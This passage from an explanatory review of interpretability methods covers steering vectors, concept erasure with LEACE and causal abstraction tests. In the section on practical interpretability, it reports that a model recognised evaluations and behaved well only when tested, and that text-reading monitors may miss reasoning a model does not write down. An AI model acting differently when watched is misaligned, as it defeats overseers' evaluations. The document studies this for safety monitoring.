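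*The Shape of Beliefs* gives a similar example. The model predicted a bell-shaped distribution, and the steering vector was the difference between the average activations for a mean of 700 and a mean of 300. Using this vector to move the mean from 300 to 500 made the distribution much too wide. Moving along the curve kept the width close to correct.

Wurgaft and colleagues' two paths start and end at the same points, so either one works for simply replacing Tuesday with Friday. The curve matters when someone wants an intermediate value or has to choose a steering strength without knowing where the path ends.

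It is also unclear whether the points between days on the circle mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the experiment on the same model but moved the activation at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The model's output no longer changed smoothly; it hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. They suggest that steering at layer 28 was smooth because that layer is close to the output, so changing the activation changes the prediction fairly directly.

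They then tested whether the model stores time of day between the days, since late on Tuesday is close to Wednesday. Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute at most. Adding a fixed vector of the same length, nearly perpendicular to the circle, changed it by one to two hours, consistently across twelve prompts.

When a prompt was evenly split between two days, the activation didn't fall in the gap between them either. It stayed in line with one of the days but was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than for a prompt that clearly indicated one day. Intensity as scaling predicts this, if intensity here means confidence.

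The study also contains some of the better evidence that representations combine by addition. Gupta and colleagues took nearly 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in the name of a day, and made six more versions of each by swapping in the other days. Activations for the same day were widely scattered, by 0.65 of the circle's radius. Subtracting the average activation of each excerpt's seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23, so the preceding text mostly added the same vector to all seven days. Some of the remaining scatter could come from effects that aren't additive, since some texts also stretched or shrank the circle, but a sum is a good first approximation.

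On this evidence, the circle of days looks like seven rays, each an ordinary linear feature. The staircase is weaker evidence than the rest, because nobody fully understands why models are less sensitive in some regions, and part of the effect came from the names of the days among the possible outputs. Days are also naturally separate, whereas ages or colours might fill in their curves. Gupta and colleagues left those for later work.

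### Why steering is unreliable

Researchers knew steering vectors were unreliable before they explored these shapes. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a vector's effect varied widely between inputs. A vector that worked on average could do nothing on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others. Some behaviours couldn't be steered at all, and vectors often stopped working when the prompt changed.

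The study investigated why steering fails, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Two measurements predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably. The first was directional agreement, the average cosine between each training pair's difference and the final steering vector s. The second was how far apart the examples with and without the behaviour lay along s, relative to their spread. The study concludes that steering fails because a single direction is too simple to approximate representations that are often nonlinear.

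A non-additive code would produce low agreement. In the code where a alone gives (1, 0), b alone gives (0, 1) and both give (−1, −1), introducing a moves the activation by (1, 0) when b is absent and by (−1, −2) when b is present. If half the training pairs contain b, the steering vector s is the average of these changes, (0, −1). Its cosine is 0 with the first change and 0.89 with the second. Adding s to a text with neither feature gives (0, −1), which doesn't represent a.

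But a perfectly linear code can also have low agreement. Suppose a feature always adds (1, 0), and the two training pairs also differ in an irrelevant property that adds (0, 3) to one difference and (0, −3) to the other. The differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and their average, (1, 0), is the right vector, but the agreement is only 0.32. Steering would seem unreliable if the irrelevant property also influenced the answer, because that property varies much more than the feature does. The two measurements therefore help predict whether steering will work, but they don't show how often nonlinearity causes steering to fail.

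The study also compared steering vectors made from seven kinds of training prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and mostly on the same behaviours. This might suggest that no behaviour has a single true direction. It is also possible that each behaviour has one, and that the different vectors share a similar component along it. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but adding either one raises the first entry by 1.

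*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) offers an explanation for erratic steering results that doesn't involve the shape of the features. A model's behaviour is far more sensitive to some directions than to others, and the paper identified the most sensitive ones from the second derivatives of a measure of the behaviour. These "sharp" directions made up only 1 to 5 per cent of a steering vector's squared length, but steering along them alone had the opposite of the intended effect 53 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the experiment. Removing them left the vector's direction and length almost unchanged, but made the behaviour respond much more evenly, with curvature typically falling fourfold. So a small part of an otherwise good vector could cause some of the erratic results. The layers after the intervention are also nonlinear, so they could respond erratically even if every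 feature were linear.

Steering that follows the geometry can also be unreliable. Feucht and colleagues changed the answers to questions about months by setting the activation's position on several decimal circles at once. This worked well on average, but it largely failed for "three months after January", even though it worked with most targets for "seven months after January".

Nobody has yet measured how much of steering vectors' unreliability comes from nonlinear features. One way to measure it would be to group the training pairs by which other features are present and make a separate vector for each group. If a code isn't additive, the vectors should differ in a consistent way, and each should work best on texts like those it came from. If the unreliability comes from noise or sensitive directions, the separate vectors should do no better than the shared one.

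### What erasing a concept leaves behind

Erasure is meant to remove a property from activations while changing them as little as possible. A company might want to remove gender from the representation of a job application, and an interpretability researcher might want to test whether a model still behaves the same without some piece of information.

The best-known method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives its formula, which in the notation used here is

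h′ = h − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Read from right to left, the formula centres the activation, rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction, uses P to pick out the part that correlates with the concept, undoes the rescaling, and subtracts the result from the original activation. For a concept with two values, P projects onto at most one direction.

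After LEACE edits an activation, no linear predictor of the concept can do better than one that ignores the activation and always gives the same answer. This theorem holds for every convex loss, including squared error and the losses normally used to train classifiers. Among all methods that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE achieves this with the smallest average squared change. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) restates the condition as zero covariance between the edited activation and the concept. For a two-valued concept, this means that both groups have the same average edited activation.

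Even some linear readers can tell two groups apart when the groups' averages are equal. Suppose nine tenths of group A are at −1 and the rest are at 9, while nine tenths of group B are at 1 and the rest are at −9. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would change nothing, yet a cut at zero puts 90 per cent of cases in the right group. This is consistent with the theorem, because a convex loss penalizes the few extreme cases so heavily that a constant guess does at least as well. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly points out that a common measure of how well a predictor ranks cases can stay above chance after erasure.

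Nonlinear readers can recover far more. Suppose a researcher uses LEACE to erase "Monday" from the toy circle, where all seven days are equally common. Monday is at (1, 0), so LEACE sets the first entry to zero and leaves the second. Monday's second entry is 0, while every other day's is at least 0.43 above or below zero. The quantity

0.43 − ReLU(h₂) − ReLU(−h₂)

is therefore positive for Monday and not for any other day. The next MLP block needs only two or three neurons to compute it. Erasing all seven labels at once would remove the whole plane, so the circle is a problem only for a researcher who doesn't know about it.

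In the toy Othello code, LEACE would remove nothing when used to erase "black or white", because colour has no covariance with m or p. The activation would satisfy the theorem but still determine the colour of every piece. The theorem's guarantee about a whole dataset also doesn't carry over to parts of it. In positions where black is about to move, colour equals m, so a linear probe reads it perfectly.

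These examples limit what erasure can show about a model. If the model's behaviour stays the same after a researcher erases a concept, the model may not use that concept, or it may be recovering it from the information that remains.

Some methods try to erase a concept so that even nonlinear classifiers can't recover it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) illustrates the problem with two groups of two points each, which a curved boundary can still separate after LEACE. Its own method moves both groups onto the same points, so no classifier can separate them. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects activations onto fewer dimensions, chosen so that the groups have similar distributions. The fewer dimensions it kept, the harder the concept was to recover, and in some settings probe accuracy fell to nearly random. But discarding dimensions usually removes other information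 too.

More thorough erasure can also have side effects. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested whether erasing features makes them harder for a network to learn. LEACE reliably made them harder to learn. The quadratic methods, which remove more than linear traces, all backfired in some way, and the paper advises caution in using them.

### If it works, does the hypothesis matter?

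A practitioner could answer that these questions don't need to be settled first. If a probe or steering vector works on held-out examples, its success is a fact about the model whether or not features combine by addition.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted roughly this attitude in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now recommend choosing a "proxy task", an objective test that tracks the real goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

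Nanda and colleagues' main example is a steering vector. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for test awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Vectors from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary steering, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions. Probes built on a few dictionary features mostly didn't cope better with unfamiliar data either, although Nanda and colleagues had expected them to.

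Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Monitors that read only a model's text may therefore miss more, which makes monitors that read activations more important.

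This is a strong reply to the claim that probes and steering need the hypothesis to be useful. Steering with the vector for test awareness exposed a flaw in Anthropic's evaluation, and proving that its features were linear would have added little. But we can't infer from the 8 per cent how much misbehaviour remained hidden, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness and may have worked better on some tests than on others.

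Validation also has a statistical limit. If a probe catches all 300 cases of deception in a held-out test, it could still miss up to 1 per cent of cases, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. That figure assumes that future cases resemble the ones in the test. Nanda and colleagues warn that they may not, with the example of a lie detector that catches only models that explicitly plan to lie. It would do very well on a test full of such lies but fail on strategic deception.

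In the non-additive code, a probe that reports a whenever the first entry of the activation is above 0.5 is perfect on texts without b but misses every case where b is also present, like the dictionary entry for a in the previous section. A held-out test will reveal this only if it includes texts with both features. If the code were linear, the two features would add to give (1, 1), and the probe would work on texts with both even if nobody had tested it on them.

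## Testing explanations when any mapping is allowed

A probe or steering vector targets one property at a time, but researchers sometimes want to explain a whole computation, including its intermediate steps. Accuracy on held-out examples isn't enough to confirm such an explanation, because different algorithms can give the same answers. Researchers usually test it by changing the network's intermediate steps and checking whether its answer changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

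The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. A network implements an algorithm if we can map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that changing an activation has the same effect as changing the matching variable. If τ is the map, i is a change to the network and ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm, then for every such change

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

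Geiger (2025) describes steering, concept erasure and sparse autoencoders in the same terms, so the choice of τ matters for many of the methods in earlier sections.

### One interchange intervention, step by step

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then checks whether B₁ and B₂ agree.

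A toy network modelled on theirs represents each object as a number. Its hidden layer has four neurons:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The first two are both zero if the first pair matches, and the last two are both zero if the second pair matches. The rest of the network computes |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the sizes of the differences within the two pairs. It answers "no" if the result is positive and "yes" otherwise.

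For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), only the first pair matches. The hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1), the result is 0.01, and the network answers "no". A second input, (1, 0, 0, 0), gives (1, 0, 0, 0) in the hidden layer, and the network again answers "no". Copying the first two hidden numbers from the second run into the first makes the hidden layer (1, 0, 0, 1). The result is then −1.98, so the network answers "yes".

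The algorithm predicts this because B₁ now comes from the second input and B₂ from the first, and both are "doesn't match", so they agree. Both original answers were "no", so the swap can't have worked by carrying over the second input's answer. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

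### Learning which part to swap

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. Suppose a network represents B₁ with the vector (1, 1) and B₂ with (1, −1). We want to copy B₁ from a run at (1, 1), where only B₁ is on, into a run at (1, −1), where only B₂ is on. Copying the first entry changes nothing, and copying the second gives (1, 1), which turns B₁ on but also turns B₂ off. Replacing the activation's component along (1, 1) correctly gives (2, 0), where both are on.

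Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation for swaps like this, which copy some of the rotated coordinates from one run to the other. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bucketing the Good Apples* that training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues report that, in networks trained on the matching task, researchers found no sets of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but a rotation was enough to find a match.

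A rotation can only isolate a flat subspace. That is enough for the circle of days, because DAS can swap the whole plane containing the circle. It doesn't work for the non-additive code, where a alone gives (1, 0), b alone gives (0, 1) and both together give (−1, −1). Copying a into a text with neither feature should change (0, 0) to (1, 0), so the swap has to replace the first entry. But when the text has b alone, the same swap changes (0, 1) to (1, 1) instead of (−1, −1).

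A nonlinear map solves this. Before the swap, it exchanges the points (−1, −1) and (1, 1) and leaves all other points unchanged. After the swap, it exchanges the two points back. Every swap then gives the right activation. The definition of causal abstraction permits this map because it doesn't require maps to be linear. Researchers use linear maps because they expect features to be linear.

### Any network, any algorithm

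Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is empty if the map can be anything reversible. Any network that solves a task then implements every algorithm for that task, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all texts can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
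- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

These conditions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights meets the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Because the inputs can be numbered, the map can set every coordinate to the input's number. Input 3 becomes (3, 3) and input 8 becomes (8, 8). To copy a variable from input 8 into input 3, we copy the first coordinate and get (8, 3). No input has this code, so we can choose which activation it stands for. The code shows that the variable comes from input 8 and everything else from input 3, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer. We then assign (8, 3) an unused activation that makes the network give that answer. There are infinitely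 many such activations, so every mixed code can have its own.

When any mapping is allowed, the map itself can carry out the algorithm, so the network only has to turn an activation into an answer. Flexible probes cause the same problem when they compute a property themselves instead of reading it from the network's activations.

Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older debate in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that under a loose enough mapping, ordinary physical objects implement programs that nobody would say they run. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also affect one another as the program's parts do. The theorem shows that even this requirement is too weak if the mapping is unrestricted.

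### Perfect scores on untrained models

Sutter and colleagues tried to find such maps in practice, since a proof that a map exists doesn't mean anyone can find it. For the nonlinear maps, they trained reversible neural networks, which can undo their own computation after a swap.

They began with small networks that had learned the matching task. With linear maps, the score for the algorithm that computes B₁ and B₂ dropped substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the two variables are easiest to find in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference between layers disappeared. Nonlinear maps still scored over 80 per cent on networks with random weights, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

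The search failed for one algorithm, which copies the first object and then works out the answer in a single step. The theorem guarantees a map for it, but the trained maps stayed near 50 per cent accuracy. They could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but not 1.28 million. The maps researchers can train are therefore much weaker than the one in the proof.

The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete texts such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Nonlinear maps scored 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size. They also found the algorithm, less accurately, in the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

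The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training started. The scores of linear maps followed the model's progress more closely and came near 100 per cent only at the end. An untrained model cannot complete these texts, so the eight-layer map must have supplied that ability.

### The dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss variables that the network uses if they allow only linear maps, but if they allow any map, they can find every algorithm for a task in every network that solves it. Finding an algorithm this way therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. Between these extremes, a more flexible map gives a higher score, and there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much.

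The danger of missing something is real for at least some small recurrent networks, because the onion code has no separate subspace for each position. It is so far hypothetical for language models. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly.

### Restricting the map

One remedy is to count a map's complexity against it. The Pythia results give this some support, because maps with one or two layers eventually did as well as the eight-layer map as the model trained. But researchers still have to decide how much accuracy justifies an extra layer. They faced the same decision with flexible probes and, according to Sutter and colleagues, proposed several measures without settling the matter. A strict limit can also exclude correct explanations. For example, the map that worked for the non-additive code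 only exchanges two points, which is far simpler than a lookup table, but a limit to linear maps would exclude it.

Geiger and colleagues instead accept unrestricted maps as a minimal definition of implementation, but argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network does on new inputs. A lookup table can't do this, because it has no entries for those inputs.

Sutter and colleagues ran such a test on the largest Pythia model, training the map on one set of names and evaluating it on another. On the untrained model, even the complex maps now failed. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear one scored reasonably well. This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, though it comes from one task and one model size.

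It also depended on choosing the right kind of new input. The main experiments had already evaluated the models on new sentences, but the untrained models scored 100 per cent on them because the names were familiar. In another task, the map might rely on something that nobody thinks to vary.

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* points out that an algorithm can match a network on every tested input and still predict wrongly when the range of inputs is extended. For example, the toy matching network matches the algorithm perfectly if every object is 0 or 1. But if the first pair differs by 300 and the second by 1, the network computes 299 − 297.99 = 1.01 and outputs "no", while the algorithm outputs "yes". The post mainly argues that even on the tested inputs, a valid abstraction can misdescribe how the network reaches its answer.

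An average score can hide this kind of partial match. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(p and q) or r". DAS found a place in the middle of the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with a score of 0.78. They then looked for a group of inputs that could all be swapped without errors. For most inputs in that group, "p and q" was false, so the answer was r. The place held r, which matches the answer on those inputs but not on the rest. A classifier could predict which group a new input belonged to.

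This method has worked with linear maps and with swaps of whole activations. It would help less with a very flexible map, which could score perfectly on every input and leave no failures to study.

A map could also be limited to information that later layers can read. This could rule out the map in the proof, which may have to distinguish activations so similar that later layers would respond to them in almost the same way. Requiring swapped activations to look normal wouldn't be enough alone, because when a swap requires an activation that leads to "yes", the map can use a point extremely close to a normal activation that does.

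A limit on how much the map can magnify small differences would be more effective. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes such a limit in its definition of a representation, which allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, so a faint trace in the activation stays faint. A nonlinear version could limit how far apart the map moves two nearby activations, but nobody appears to have tested whether that would separate trained networks from untrained ones.

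*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) theoretically examines another restriction, which requires each concept to have its own block of learned coordinates. This restriction can't be enough on its own, because the maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem also give each variable its own coordinates.

### Linear maps can find too much

Even with linear maps, researchers can find structure that isn't there. In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) point to a 2023 result from Wu and colleagues, who found that DAS had a substantial effect on the outputs of randomly initialised models, and also when it was trained to produce irrelevant next words. There should be no mechanism to find in either case. For this reason, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts included control tasks in CausalGym, their 2024 benchmark. After correcting for the controls, they found DAS less selective on average than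 methods that don't train on the effect they measure, including a simple difference between two average activations.

This is less surprising given how much freedom a linear search has. Choosing a 500-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space means setting 250,000 independent numbers. An untrained network also preserves a lot of information about its input, which the search can use. Sutter and colleagues noticed that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that these maps were partly learning the task too.

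Any such search, linear or not, therefore needs the same control as a probe, a comparison with an untrained copy of the network. If the trained network scores 95 per cent and the untrained one scores 60, the difference needs explaining. If both score 100, the test doesn't show whether the trained network uses the algorithm. Even a large difference only partly supports a particular algorithm, because training changes many other things about the network.

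Rozner and Shain test representations without using a map. They briefly train a language model on one deliberately wrong example, such as "A glam quacks" instead of "A duck quacks", and measure which other sentences the change affects. If the model represents duck the animal separately from duck the food, the change should mainly affect other sentences about the animal.

They tested this on trained and untrained models. One experiment used words such as "teacher" and "taller", where the ending "-er" has different functions. In the trained language model RoBERTa-large, the pattern of spread separated the two functions with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. With random weights, the score was 0.52. For different senses of the same word, the score was 0.85 in the trained model and 0.52 with random weights.

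The method makes no assumption about the shape of a representation, and it passes the test that DAS fails. But it can show only that two sentences share something the model uses when it learns. It can't show how the model encodes what they share or which steps the model takes to reach an answer. Rozner and Shain also found that the results depended on how the model splits words into tokens.

### Swapping whole activations

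Another experiment that needs no map is activation patching, which copies an entire activation, at one layer and one token, from one run into another. It works the same way whether the features are straight, curved or non-additive, because it copies the whole code at once. It is good at showing where information is. If copying the activation at the word "August" in early layers changes the answer, but copying it in late layers does not, then by the late layers the model no longer uses that position to determine the month.

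Because the swap copies everything, it can't isolate a variable. Copying all four hidden numbers in the toy matching network always produces the second input's answer, whichever algorithm the network uses, and even with random weights. The test is more informative in a transformer, where one token's activation is only part of the information available to later layers.

Careful choice of prompts can partly replace a map. If two prompts differ only in the day they mention, swapping activations between them transfers only what depends on the day. Engels and colleagues judged their edits to the circle of days by comparing them with swaps of this kind.

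Swapping whole activations can't show how features combine. Suppose we copy the activation from a text with both a and b into a text with only b. This changes (0, 1) to (−1, −1) in the non-additive code and to (1, 1) in an additive code, but in both cases the model then behaves as though a were present.
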